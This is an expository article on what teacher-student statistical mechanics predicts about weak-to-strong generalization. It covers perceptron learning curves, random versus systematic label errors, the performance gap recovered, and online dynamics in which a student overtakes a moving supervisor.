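# What teacher-student statistical mechanics predicts about supervising stronger models with weaker labels

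## The teacher-student method and the problem of weak labels

The teacher-student method is a way of studying machine learning with models simple enough to solve exactly. A teacher network with fixed weights defines the right answers. A student network trains on labelled examples, and researchers calculate its error as a function of the number of examples. Physicists developed the method in the late 1980s with tools from the theory of disordered magnets. In recent years, theorists have used the same mathematics to study what a model learns when its labels come from a supervisor worse than itself.

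The question comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. A standard way to steer a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and training reinforces the highly rated ones. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) addresses the case where raters cannot, such as when a model writes a million lines of complicated code, too much for any human to check reliably for safety or faithfulness to the request. As a stand-in, the researchers trained large language models on labels from small ones, and the large models usually ended up more accurate than their supervisors.

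It is not obvious why a strong model should outperform the weaker model that labels its training data, since training pushes it to reproduce those labels, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues offered a reason for hope: a strong pretrained model may already represent the task well, so the weak labels only have to bring out what is there. Both arguments are plausible, but they don't establish which effect is larger. In a solvable mathematical model we can calculate the answer, though only for that model.

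The effect of wrong labels on the student depends largely on whether the errors are random or systematic. Random errors are independent from one example to the next, so they average out over many examples. A systematic error is a fixed function of the input, so the same sort of question gets the same wrong answer every time, and a student can learn that pattern just as it learns the correct one. Weak models mostly make errors that depend on the input, which Burns and colleagues consider much harder to deal with than uniform label noise.

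### Truth, weak supervisor and student

Every version of the problem involves a truth, a weak supervisor and a student. The truth is the rule the student should learn. The student has no access to it and trains on labels from the weak supervisor, which is an imperfect model or person. The student is scored only against the truth.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) sets up this problem for linear rules, where the correct answer for an input x is the product x·β* and β* is a vector of true coefficients. The supervisor first fits a rule to n examples with noisy versions of the correct answers. It then labels m fresh inputs, and the student trains only on these pseudo-labels (labels that a model has produced). Each model's error is the mean squared distance between its predictions and x·β* on new inputs. The gain is the supervisor's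 error minus the student's, and weak-to-strong generalization means that this gain is above zero. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly has zero gain.

The word "teacher" has two meanings in this literature. In the older physics papers it means the truth. In Kinzel's *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* (1997), for instance, a student perceptron learns from a teacher perceptron that is right by definition, so the student cannot outperform it. In much of the newer literature, including Zeinalpour and Najafi's work, the teacher is the weak supervisor, and the aim is to explain how a student can outperform it. Miyoshi and Okada's *Analysis of on-line learning* (2005) has the truth, a weak supervisor and a student in one model, and calls the first two the "true teacher" and the "moving teacher", which goes around the true one. The terms truth, weak supervisor and student avoid this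 ambiguity.

Experiments usually report a ratio in place of the raw gain. It needs one more model, the strong ceiling: the same strong model, trained on correct labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR), which Burns and colleagues introduced and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out as a formula, is

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor),

where each term is a performance such as test accuracy. Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%. The student has closed 12 of the 20 points, so PGR is 0.6. A value of 1 means that weak labels did as well as correct ones, 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and a student worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR. The ratio gets jumpy when the gap is small. With a supervisor at 78% and the same ceiling, a single point of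 accuracy moves PGR by 0.5.

### Two perceptrons on random inputs

The simplest case to solve is the perceptron, a network with one layer of weights. It takes an input of d numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the sum, +1 or −1. Its weight vector is perpendicular to a flat boundary through the origin, and the output depends on which side of that boundary the input is on.

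Let the truth be a perceptron with weight vector B and the student one with weight vector W, and let the inputs be random with no preferred direction. How often do the two disagree? Only the part of the input that lies in the plane through B and W affects either output, so the problem shrinks to two dimensions, a step that *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also uses. In that plane each perceptron's boundary is a line, and the two lines cross at the same angle θ that separates B from W. The perceptrons disagree inside the two opposite wedges between the lines. Each wedge covers θ out of the full 2π, and every direction is equally likely, so the chance of disagreement is θ/π. The overlap R is the cosine of θ, which gives the formula in Kinzel's lecture:

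generalization error = arccos(R) / π.

| Overlap R | Angle | Share of inputs on which the two disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90° | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 33.3% |
| 0.9 | 25.8° | 14.4% |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 4.5% |
| 1 | 0° | 0% |

When the overlap R is close to 1, the error shrinks only as the square root of 1 − R. Raising R from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts 1 − R tenfold but reduces the error by a factor of only about three.

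A weak supervisor whose overlap with the truth is 0.9 mislabels 14.4% of inputs. These errors are systematic, because a fixed perceptron always gives the same answer to the same input. A student that learns exactly the supervisor's weights makes all the same errors. A student whose weight vector lies halfway along the arc from supervisor to truth is wrong on 7.2% of inputs, which gives a PGR of 0.5 if the ceiling is perfect. This student also disagrees with its training labels on 7.2% of inputs. A student has to differ from its supervisor to improve, but not every difference helps. In a space of many dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the truth, so a student that moves the same 12.9 degrees from the supervisor in a random direction has an overlap of about 0.88 with the truth and an error of about 16%, worse than the supervisor's. Any explanation of weak-to-strong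 generalization in such a model therefore has to identify what moves the student towards the truth, whether that is its architecture, its prior training, the number of labels, or the point at which training stops.

### Why a few numbers are enough

The formula needs only R, however many weights the perceptron has. Something similar holds for a much wider class of models, for two reasons.

The first is the central limit theorem. A network with one or more hidden units depends on the input through weighted sums of its components. When the input has many independent random components, these sums follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and a Gaussian with mean zero is fully determined by its variances and correlations. These are given by the squared lengths of the weight vectors and the dot products between them, so the error depends only on these quantities, called overlaps. *Learning curves for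 the multi-class teacher-student perceptron* (2022) derives the same result for classification into several classes. Physicists call such summary numbers order parameters, by analogy with a magnet's magnetization, which summarizes the states of its many atoms in a single number. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (Goldt, Advani and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where inputs have 784 components, and both truth and student have four hidden units. The student has 3,136 first-layer weights, but its error depends on only 26 changing overlaps: sixteen between the student's units and the truth's, and ten among the student's own.

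The second reason is that in a very large system the order parameters hardly vary from one random training set to another. Two students trained on different sets have different weights but almost the same overlap with the truth. An average over all training sets therefore describes a typical single run.

The teacher-student method yields a useful learning curve only if the amount of data grows with the size of the problem. If the dimension d goes to infinity while the number of labels n stays constant, the student learns next to nothing about the truth, and if n grows much faster than d, a student that can represent the truth learns all of it. The proportional regime lies between these cases. Cui (2024), in *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks*, defines it as the limit in which n and d both go to infinity while the ratio α = n/d, the number of labels per dimension, stays finite.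 The resulting curve of error against α is exact down to the constants, but only for one specified distribution of inputs, one truth and one training procedure. Worst-case learning theory, the main alternative, gives guarantees for any distribution of inputs, but these can be far too loose to show what usually happens.

*Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) studies a model in which learning differs drastically from what worst-case bounds describe, and Kinzel gives the calculation in its simplest form. The truth and the student are perceptrons whose weights can only be +1 or −1, and training is noisy, with a "temperature" T that sets how readily the student accepts errors on its training examples. Reducing training errors favours a high overlap with the truth, but an enormous number of weight vectors have an overlap near zero and only one has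 an overlap of 1. At high temperature, the outcome of this trade-off depends only on α/T. Below 1.69, the best compromise is a mediocre student. At 1.69, the equilibrium error jumps from about 30% to zero, whereas worst-case bounds describe a smooth improvement with more data.

### Three ways to calculate the order parameters

The methods differ in which kind of training they describe and in how much of the result mathematicians have proved.

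The replica method describes where training ends. It starts from a quantity Z, a sum over all possible weight vectors in which each vector counts for more the better it fits the training set. The order parameters follow from the average of ln Z over training sets, which is too hard to compute directly. The average of Z^k for a whole number k is manageable, because it amounts to k copies of the student that share one training set. The method computes that average, extends the resulting formula to fractional k, and uses the identity

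⟨ln Z⟩ = limit, as k goes to 0, of d⟨Z^k⟩/dk,

where the angle brackets stand for the average over training sets. Along the way it needs a guess about how the copies relate to one another. The simplest guess, replica symmetry, is that every pair of copies has the same overlap; where this fails, the calculation has to allow for a more complicated pattern.

The step from whole numbers of copies to almost none has no general justification, and *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) still warns that its replica calculation relies on an "inherently non-rigorous" method. The method nevertheless has a very good record. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) notes several cases in which rigorous work later confirmed its predictions, most notably for a standard model of disordered magnets. According to *Neural networks* (Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023), a 2018 proof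 by Barbier and colleagues established the whole replica-symmetric picture for perceptrons when the student knows how the labels arose and makes optimal use of its data. *The committee machine* (Aubin, Maillard and colleagues, 2018) extended the proof to a class of two-layer networks, under one unproven technical assumption. These theorems do not automatically cover a student that makes wrong assumptions about how its labels arose, as a student with a weak supervisor often does.

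In online learning, where the student uses each example only once, differential equations describe how the order parameters change during training. Each example changes the overlaps by an amount of order 1/d, so their path over many examples becomes smooth, with time measured in labels per dimension. Several physicists derived the equations by heuristic arguments in the 1990s. Goldt and colleagues later proved for two-layer networks that, over any fixed stretch of training, the expected distance between the actual order parameters and the solution of the equations is at most a constant divided by √d. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs and a bounded, smooth activation function (the nonlinear step in each hidden unit), so it doesn't cover the ReLU function common in practice.

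When the student passes over the same data repeatedly, its weights become correlated with the examples and these simple equations no longer hold. Dynamical mean-field theory handles that case, and *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2026) reviews it. The theory tracks functions of two times rather than a few numbers. These functions measure how similar the system is to its earlier state and how strongly it still responds to an earlier disturbance.

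Deterministic equivalents come from random-matrix theory and apply to models that are linear in their trainable weights. The main example is ridge regression, which fits a linear rule by least squares with a penalty (the "ridge") on large weights. Its error has an explicit formula, but the formula contains the covariance matrix of the training inputs, which is different for every training set. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, explain how to replace that random matrix with the fixed covariance of the whole population of inputs by changing the ridge to a new effective value. If the inputs have unit variance in every direction, there is no penalty, and the number of labels per dimension, α, is less than 1, the effective ridge is 1/α − 1. A student with half as many labels as dimensions therefore behaves on average as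 if it had a penalty of 1. Scarce data limit the student's weights much as a deliberate penalty would, which may keep the student from learning some of its supervisor's mistakes.

This method is the best justified of the three for models of finite size. *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) proves deterministic equivalents for a finite number n of labels, under conditions on the inputs, with a probability of failure that shrinks as a power of n. Such a proof establishes that the formula is correct for the model, but only experiments can provide evidence on whether a linear model with random inputs resembles a language model.

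### From spin glasses to weak supervision

In the 1970s theorists worked out how to treat spin glasses, magnets with randomly mixed interactions, and in 1982 John Hopfield described a network memory that obeys the same mathematics. Elizabeth Gardner shifted the focus from a network's states to its weights in 1988, when she calculated how many random labels a perceptron can reproduce. The answer is two per dimension. Below that number a perceptron can typically fit any labels, even coin flips, so a perfect fit to a weak supervisor's labels is no evidence that the student has learned a rule. Work on learning a rule from examples, such as that of Seung and colleagues, followed within a few years, and equations for online learning followed in the mid-1990s. Interest revived in the late 2010s, when deep networks with far more weights than training examples turned out to generalize well, contrary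 to worst-case theory. *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (2017) reflected this renewed interest, and by 2018 Aubin and colleagues described a "strong revival". The proofs for perceptrons and two-layer networks date from the same years. Gabrié and colleagues judge that replica calculations apparently fall short for general deep networks, so the exact results on weak supervision concern perceptrons, linear models and networks with at most a few trainable layers.

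## Equilibrium calculations: random and systematic label errors

Equilibrium calculations describe where training ends, and for most students they require the replica method. A student that follows the Hebb rule is an exception. It adds each input vector to its weights if the label is +1 and subtracts it if the label is −1, whether or not it already classifies that input correctly. Its weights are a plain sum over examples, so comparing random with systematic label errors takes only a few lines of algebra.

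### Random flips

The correct labels again come from a perceptron with weight vector B, which now has length 1. The inputs have d independent components with mean zero and variance 1, and each training label is flipped with probability p, independently of the input and the other labels. Horner and Kühn (1996), in *Neural Networks*, calculate the error for correct labels by splitting the student's weights into a part along B and a part perpendicular to it. Label flips change only the part along B.

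A correctly labelled input moves the student along B by √(2/π), or about 0.8, on average, and a flipped one moves it back by the same amount. After n labels, the part along B has a length of about n(1 − 2p)√(2/π). Perpendicular to B, the label has no relation to the input, so each example contributes a step of length about √d in a random direction. Random steps mostly cancel, and n of them lead only about √(nd) away from the start. These two lengths determine the angle between student and truth. With α = n/d labels per dimension, its cosine is

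R = [1 + π / (2α(1 − 2p)²)]^(−1/2).

In *On-Line Learning with Restricted Training Sets*, Rae, Sollich and Coolen solve a more general case, in which a Hebbian student repeatedly draws examples from a fixed training set. Their result reduces to this formula after long training without weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights). The errors in their simulations with 5,000 and 10,000 input dimensions closely match their theory.

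The flip rate p enters the formula only through the product α(1 − 2p)². For this student, flipping labels therefore has exactly the same effect on the error as keeping only a fraction (1 − 2p)² of a clean data set. If 30% of labels are wrong, the fraction is 0.4², or 0.16. With 100 labels per dimension, the student then does as well as it would with 16 correct labels per dimension. Its overlap with the truth is 0.954 and its error is 9.7%, about a third of the error rate in its labels. As the number of labels grows, the error goes to zero for any flip rate below one half, but halving it takes about four times as many labels.

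Whether label errors average out also depends on the training rule. *On-line learning of non-monotonic rules by simple perceptron* analyses a student that sees each example once and changes its weights only after a mistake. When a small fraction p of labels is flipped, the student's error levels off at about 2√p/π, however many more labels it sees. With 1% of labels wrong, that is 6.4%.

### The same error rate from a fixed weak perceptron

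Now let a fixed perceptron with weight vector V produce the labels. It is also wrong on 30% of inputs, which means that its overlap with the truth is c = cos(0.3π), or about 0.59. As labels for V, these are all correct, so the student's overlap with V follows the formula with p = 0. The rest of the student's weights point in a random direction perpendicular to V, and so almost perpendicular to B as well. The student's overlap with the truth is therefore

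R = c · [1 + π / (2α)]^(−1/2).

More labels bring the second factor closer to 1 but don't change c, so the student's error falls from 50% towards 30% and never goes below 30%.

The table gives the Hebbian student's error against the truth. All three weak sources of labels are wrong on 30% of inputs.

| Labels per dimension | Correct labels | Random flips | A new weak perceptron for each label | One fixed weak perceptron |
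| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 28.6% | 40.2% | 36.0% | 38.1% |
| 10 | 12.0% | 24.9% | 18.9% | 31.6% |
| 100 | 4.0% | 9.7% | 6.7% | 30.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |

The fourth column comes from another noise model that Rae and colleagues solve, in which random disturbances to the true weights produce a different weak perceptron for every example. Each of these perceptrons is as inaccurate as the fixed one, but their errors point in different directions and cancel. These errors also do less harm than random flips at the same rate, because a weak perceptron errs mostly on inputs close to the true boundary, which contribute little to the component of a Hebbian student's weights along B. A 30% error rate from such perceptrons has the same effect as random flips at a rate of sin²(0.15π), or about 21%.

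For the same reason, the fixed weak perceptron is a better source of labels than random flips when labels are scarce. The two error curves cross at about 2.8 labels per dimension. In an experiment with fewer labels, systematic errors would appear less harmful than random ones, and the error floor they cause would become visible only with more data.

A real supervisor probably makes both kinds of error. Suppose a perceptron that is wrong on 10% of inputs produces the labels, and 25% of them are then flipped at random. The labels are again wrong 30% of the time (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25). The student's error approaches 10% as the number of labels grows, and is 12.6% at 100 labels per dimension. If the strong ceiling is the same student trained on 100 correct labels per dimension, PGR is 0.67 for these mixed errors, 0.78 for purely random flips and slightly negative for the fixed weak perceptron.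 Label accuracy is the same in all three cases, so it alone cannot predict how well the student will do.

Testing on more labels from the same supervisor can't show which student is more accurate either. *On-line learning of non-monotonic rules by simple perceptron* follows Biehl and colleagues in distinguishing the generalization error, measured against the truth, from the prediction error, measured against new noisy labels. When labels are flipped at random with probability p, the prediction error is p + (1 − 2p) times the generalization error. At 100 labels per dimension, the student with randomly flipped labels disagrees with 34% of new labels. The student of the fixed weak perceptron disagrees with its supervisor on only 4% of new inputs, although it is wrong about the truth three times as often as the first student.

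### Students that fit their labels more closely

When labels are correct, the Hebb rule's error shrinks as 1/√α. The error of a perceptron picked at random from all those that fit every label shrinks faster, as about 0.62/α, according to Horner and Kühn. The weights of such a student depend on all the examples jointly, so theorists analyze it with replica calculations. Györgyi and Tishby were among the first to apply these to a perceptron that infers a rule from noisy examples. In *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule (1989)*, they also examined how thermal noise in training can improve generalization.

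*Phase transitions in the generalization behaviour of multilayer perceptrons* (Schottky and Krey, 1997) works this out in detail. The student is a weight vector drawn at random from all possible ones, with probability proportional to e^(−E/T), where E is the number of training labels the vector gets wrong and T is the temperature. At T = 0, only the vectors with the fewest training errors remain. Every flip rate p has a matching temperature, given by p = 1/(1 + e^(1/T)), so T = 1 matches 27% wrong labels. At the matching temperature, each vector is drawn with the same probability that it is the true one, given the labels.

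For a student at the matching temperature with few labels per dimension (α), flips again multiply the effective number of labels by (1 − 2p)². With many labels, flips reduce the effective number further, but the error still shrinks as 1/α. At p = 0.3, Schottky and Krey's formula gives an error of about 6.0/α, against 0.625/α for correct labels, so the student needs about ten times as many noisy labels to reach the same error. At 100 noisy labels per dimension, its error is about 6%, compared with 9.7% for the Hebbian student.

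Flips can also delay the start of learning. In the two-unit parity machine, each hidden unit receives its own half of the input, and the output is the product of the two units' signs. If all labels are correct, a student of this type does no better than guessing until it has π²/8 (about 1.2) labels per dimension. If 30% of labels are wrong, the threshold rises to 7.7.

Schottky and Krey add noise to the inputs of the hidden units, which mostly changes the labels of examples near the boundary. With few labels, a small amount of this noise hardly matters. With many, it is worse than random flips because the student's error shrinks only as 1/√α. The error shrinks this slowly because the examples that would locate the boundary precisely have unreliable labels. The student still approaches the true rule because the noise is drawn independently for each example.

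### The cost of a perfect fit

Gardner's limit of two random labels per dimension rises if most of the labels follow a rule. Below this higher limit, a student at zero temperature is a random draw from the perfect fits, so it reproduces every wrong label in its training set. Schottky and Krey calculate that when 27% of labels are wrong, this student's overlap with the truth rises with the number of labels at first, then falls as that number approaches the limit. They also find that the student that separates the two classes by the widest margin does better than the random draw when labels are few, but worse close to the limit.

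Raising the temperature allows some training errors, mostly on labels that are themselves wrong. Schottky and Krey illustrate this with a perceptron that has ten inputs and twenty training examples, five of them with flipped labels. They drew a large number of random students. In one typical run, 215 students fitted all twenty labels and so gave the wrong answer on all five flipped examples. Among students that failed to fit exactly one label, 1,746 missed a flipped label and 1,146 missed a correct one, although there were three times as many correct labels. Flipped labels conflict with the pattern in the others, so fitting them rules out many weight vectors that are otherwise good.

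With 27% wrong labels, the best temperature for a single randomly drawn student rises with the amount of data. It is zero up to about 0.6 labels per dimension, reaches about 0.35 at five labels per dimension, and approaches 0.6 with unlimited data, still below the matching value of 1. The average of all the students in the ensemble does best exactly at the matching temperature but performs almost as well at nearby temperatures, so a rough estimate of the noise level is enough.

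The size of the benefit from a higher temperature is less certain than the early calculations implied. When there are too many wrong labels to fit, the students with the fewest training errors form separate groups, each getting a different set of labels wrong, and replica symmetry fails. A 1990 paper by Györgyi used the replica-symmetric formula in this regime and found a large benefit from training noise. In Schottky and Krey's corrected calculation, the low-temperature student does almost as well as the best one. The correction does not change the benefit at two labels per dimension, because a perceptron can still fit all the labels there and replica symmetry holds. Seung and colleagues found that error need not increase with temperature when the student cannot represent the rule exactly.

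The Bayes-optimal prediction has the lowest possible error. It takes a vote among all weight vectors, each weighted by its probability of being the true one. *Calculation of the Learning Curve of Bayes Optimal Classification Algorithm (1991)* shows that for a perceptron with noisy labels, this vote has a lower error than a single weight vector drawn at random with the same probabilities, by a factor that approaches √2 as data accumulate. With 30% of labels flipped and 100 labels per dimension, voting lowers the error from about 6% to a little over 4%.

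### Regularization in modern classifiers

Practitioners generally train a student by minimizing a loss, usually with a penalty on large weights, rather than drawing one at random. *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) proved the replica formula for this kind of training with any convex loss and a squared penalty on the weights. Simulations with 1,000 input dimensions match the formula's predictions.

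Changing the penalty's strength interpolates between the students above. With a very strong penalty, minimizing any of the usual losses gives the Hebbian student, because the weights stay so small that every example contributes equally. As the penalty goes to zero, logistic regression on separable labels converges to the widest-margin student. On correct labels, Aubin and colleagues find that logistic regression with the best penalty comes extremely close to the Bayes-optimal error, while ridge regression never does. The logistic error shrinks as 1/α, whereas standard worst-case bounds guarantee only 1/√α. These results give the strong ceiling, but they do not show how close each loss comes to the optimum when labels are wrong.

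*Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to two-layer students with many hidden units but far more inputs, and includes label noise, temperature and weight decay. It calculates which weight decay brings the student closest to the Bayes-optimal error. In the paper's experiments, ordinary gradient descent generalized as well as the noisy training that the theory describes, which suggests that the equilibrium results apply beyond students drawn at random. The label noise is again independent across examples.

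### Why better training does not remove a systematic error

All of these improvements depend on conflicts between wrong labels and the rest of the data. Labels from a fixed weak perceptron have no such conflicts, because the supervisor's weight vector fits all of them.

The ceiling on the Hebbian student's overlap applies to any training method that treats all directions alike, provided the inputs have no preferred direction. The labels depend only on V, so the data don't distinguish between directions perpendicular to V. Any deviation of the student from V is therefore in a random direction, which is almost perpendicular to the truth. The student's overlap with the truth is then c times its overlap with the supervisor, at any temperature, with any weight penalty and after any number of training steps. A more efficient method only reproduces the supervisor's mistakes from fewer labels. Horner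 and Kühn give the Bayes-optimal error on correct labels as about 0.44/α, so at 100 labels per dimension a Bayes-optimal student that treated its labels as correct would differ from the supervisor on less than half a percent of inputs.

Telling the student how far the supervisor is from the truth does not help either. In practice, a student does not know the model behind its labels, as Aubin and colleagues note in their 2018 work on the committee machine. But even a student that knew V, and knew that the truth lies at an angle of 54° from V, could not get its error below 30%. The possible truths would form a cone around V, all equally likely, and a vote among them would reproduce V's answers. The labels do not contain the information needed to separate the supervisor's mistakes from the rule.

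This floor applies only if a perceptron can copy the supervisor's mistakes. A supervisor that is always wrong on the 30% of inputs closest to the true boundary, and always right elsewhere, makes systematic errors that no perceptron can reproduce. The solution by Rae and colleagues covers this case. For a Hebbian student, each of these labels is worth 0.73 of a correct one, so at 100 labels per dimension the error is 4.6%, against 4.0% with correct labels. A student that minimizes its disagreements with the labels does less well, because it can match some of the wrong labels by tilting its boundary. The perceptron with the fewest disagreements lies 19° from the truth and has an error of 10.6%, still far below the supervisor's 30%. So even a student without prior knowledge can correct systematic errors if it cannot reproduce them.

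When the student can express the supervisor's systematic errors, any improvement has to come from something the symmetric model leaves out. Real inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, and pretraining makes some rules easier for the student to learn than others. Either can bias the student's deviations from its supervisor towards the truth or away from it. The argument also doesn't apply to a supervisor that changes during training, because its mistakes are no longer a fixed function of the input. The 30% floor therefore applies to perceptrons that start with no prior training and learn from structureless inputs. It does not carry over to language models, which have structured inputs and extensive prior training.

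## Exact learning dynamics: students that overtake their supervisors

The 30% floor applies to a student whose supervisor is frozen. If the supervisor is still learning, its weights and therefore its mistakes change from one label to the next, so a student that combines labels from different times can cancel some of the mistakes. Miyoshi and Okada solved the simplest model of this kind exactly.

### A supervisor that never settles

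The truth, the supervisor and the student are linear rules with weight vectors B, V and W. Each one's output is the product of its weights with the input, plus fresh Gaussian noise n. B again has length 1, and the d input components again have variance 1. For every new input, the supervisor sees the noisy output of the truth and takes a gradient step that reduces the squared difference from its own output. The student does the same with the supervisor's output:

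V ← V + (η_V/d) (B·x + n_B − V·x − n_V) x

W ← W + (η_W/d) (V·x + n_V − W·x − n_W) x.

Here η_V and η_W are the learning rates, and σ_B², σ_V² and σ_W² are the noise variances. Because η_V stays constant, noisy labels keep perturbing the supervisor however long it trains, so it ends up fluctuating around the truth at a constant average distance.

In a large system, five order parameters describe the whole process. With time t measured in labels per dimension, they obey

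d(B·V)/dt = η_V (1 − B·V)

d(B·W)/dt = η_W (B·V − B·W)

d|V|²/dt = 2η_V (B·V − |V|²) + η_V² (1 + |V|² − 2B·V + σ_B² + σ_V²)

d(V·W)/dt = η_V (B·W − V·W) + η_W (|V|² − V·W) + η_V η_W (B·V − B·W − |V|² + V·W − σ_V²)

d|W|²/dt = 2η_W (V·W − |W|²) + η_W² (|V|² + |W|² − 2V·W + σ_V² + σ_W²).

Terms with a single learning rate describe how the labels pull the student's weights, and terms with a product of two learning rates come from the random change that each example makes to them. If either learning rate exceeds 2, the random changes outweigh the pull and the weights diverge.

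The long-run values follow from setting the right-hand sides to zero. Both B·V and B·W become 1, so supervisor and student each contain the true rule in full. Their weights are wrong only because they also contain a part perpendicular to B. For the supervisor, the squared length of that part is

|V|² − 1 = η_V (σ_B² + σ_V²) / (2 − η_V).

Miyoshi and Okada work through an example with η_V = 1 and noise variances of 0.2 for the truth, 0.3 for the supervisor and 0.4 for the student. The supervisor's perpendicular part then has a squared length of 0.5. They define error as half the mean squared difference between the noisy outputs, which gives the supervisor an error of ½(0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3) = 0.5. Half of that comes from wrong weights and half from output noise, which no amount of learning removes. For the student, the same steps give

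|W|² − 1 = 0.6 η_W (1 + η_W) / (2 − η_W).

This quantity goes to zero as η_W does. The student's weights then converge to the true weights, and its error approaches ½(0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3, which is entirely output noise. The table shows the long-run values for other learning rates. The supervisor has an error of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.816 in every case.

| Student's learning rate | Student's error | Student's overlap with the truth |
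| --- | --- | --- |
| near 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 1.2 | 1.29 | 0.58 |

The student has a lower error than its supervisor if its learning rate is below 0.59, and a higher overlap if the rate is below 0.67. (Miyoshi and Okada give 0.58 and 0.70, but solving their equations gives the values used here.) The thresholds differ only because the student's output is noisier than the supervisor's, which raises its error but doesn't affect its overlap.

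If the student and supervisor both start from random weights and the student's learning rate is 0.3, the supervisor is ahead at first. The student overtakes it in error after about 4.6 labels per dimension and in overlap after about 5.25. Simulations with 1,000 input dimensions follow the theoretical curves closely.

### Why a slow student does better

Averaged over inputs, each step moves the student a small fraction of the way towards the supervisor's current weights. The student's weights are therefore close to a moving average of the supervisor's past weights, with a memory of about 1/η_W labels per dimension. Over time, the supervisor's old errors fade and new ones replace them. *Statistical Mechanics of Time Domain Ensemble Learning* solves the same kind of learner and shows that the correlation between its deviations from the truth at two times falls as e^(−ηt), where t is the number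 of labels per dimension between them. At a learning rate of 1, 5% of the correlation remains after three labels per dimension. The average of the learner's weights over many widely separated times is exactly the truth.

A student with a learning rate of 0.1 averages over about ten labels per dimension, and the supervisor's errors change several times in that period. The errors are systematic at any one moment, but over the whole period they behave much like random errors. A student with a learning rate of 1.2 averages over less time than the supervisor takes to change, so it learns the supervisor's current errors and adds random fluctuations of its own.

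The same effect occurs in ordinary training. *Understanding SGD with Exponential Moving Average* (Li and Gu, 2025) proves for linear regression that a moving average of a model's weights always has a smaller error from noise than the latest weights do. The supervisor could therefore have improved by learning more slowly. With a learning rate of 0.3 instead of 1, its overlap with the truth would be 0.96, higher than the 0.94 of a student that learns at the same rate from the faster supervisor. The student overtakes a supervisor that uses good data poorly, and it can do so only because the supervisor's labels keep providing new information about the truth.

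When noise makes the supervisor's output too high, the student moves towards the high value while the supervisor corrects itself downwards. Early in the example, this makes the overlap between student and supervisor negative, so the student turns slightly away from the model it is imitating.

### When neither model can represent the truth

In the linear model, a student that gets ahead of its supervisor stays ahead. Urakami, Miyoshi and Okada, in *Statistical Mechanics of On-line Learning*, found that this does not always hold. They kept the same chain, from truth to moving supervisor to student, but chose a truth that neither learner can represent. The truth computes y = B·x and outputs the sign of (y − a)·y·(y + a), with a = 0.5. It answers like a perceptron except when y lies between −0.5 and 0.5, where its answers are reversed. The supervisor and the student are ordinary perceptrons trained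 with the perceptron rule, which changes a learner's weights only when its output disagrees with its label.

A perceptron that points exactly along B is wrong on the 38.3% of inputs that fall in the band. A tilted perceptron does better because it gains more correct answers inside the band than it loses outside it. The error is lowest at an overlap of 0.905, where the paper's formula gives 28.6%. The supervisor never reaches that overlap and keeps moving at an overlap of about 0.765, with an error of 30.9%.

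A student with a learning rate of 1 is worse than the supervisor until the end, when it catches up. Students with rates of 0.2 or less overtake the supervisor for a while, and then their error returns to the supervisor's. The slowest students overshoot, as happens at a rate of 0.01, where the overlap rises past 0.905 almost to 1 and then falls. The error therefore has two minima, and for part of the time between them the student is worse than its supervisor.

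The equation for the student's overlap R_W shows why the lead is temporary:

dR_W/dt = [ η_W (R_V − R_W)/√(2π) − R_W · d|W|/dt ] / |W|,

where R_V is the supervisor's overlap with the truth. The first term pulls the student's overlap towards the supervisor's. The second raises it as long as the student's weight vector is getting shorter. Under the perceptron rule every correction has the same size, so what matters is this size relative to the length of W. A student with a small learning rate starts with a long vector, turns slowly, and averages over many of the supervisor's positions. On average the corrections shorten the vector, so later corrections turn it further and the averaging stops working. When the length settles, the second term vanishes, and the overlap can stay constant only at R_W = R_V. The final length is proportional to the learning rate, which is why slow and fast students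 finish with the same error.

### Several supervisors and the errors they share

A student can also average over different supervisors instead of different times. Suppose K frozen supervisors each have overlap R with the truth and overlap q with one another, and all have the same length. The sum of their weight vectors has a component KR along the truth and a squared length of K + K(K − 1)q, so its overlap with the truth is

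R√K / √(1 + (K − 1)q).

As K grows, this approaches a ceiling of R/√q, which depends on how much the supervisors' errors have in common. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between two supervisors' error directions (the parts of their weights perpendicular to the truth), then q = R² + (1 − R²)ρ. If the errors are independent, ρ = 0 and q = R², so the ceiling is 1. Any shared error keeps the ceiling below 1, and adding more supervisors of the same kind cannot remove it.

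Whether a student achieves this average depends on how it learns. *Statistical Mechanics of Nonlinear On-line Learning for Ensemble Teachers* (Utsumi, Miyoshi and Okada, 2007) studies a case where the truth is now an ordinary perceptron and ten supervisors take turns labelling the data. The supervisors are perceptrons with R = 0.7 and independent errors, and each is wrong on 25.3% of inputs. A student that follows the Hebb rule ends with an overlap of 0.95 and an error of 9.9%, because its weight vector grows without limit and old labels never lose their influence. A student that follows the perceptron rule with a small learning rate does better than its supervisors for a time, then returns to an error of 25.3%, for the same reason as in the model with one moving supervisor. The number and variety of supervisors affect this student's lowest error but not its final error.

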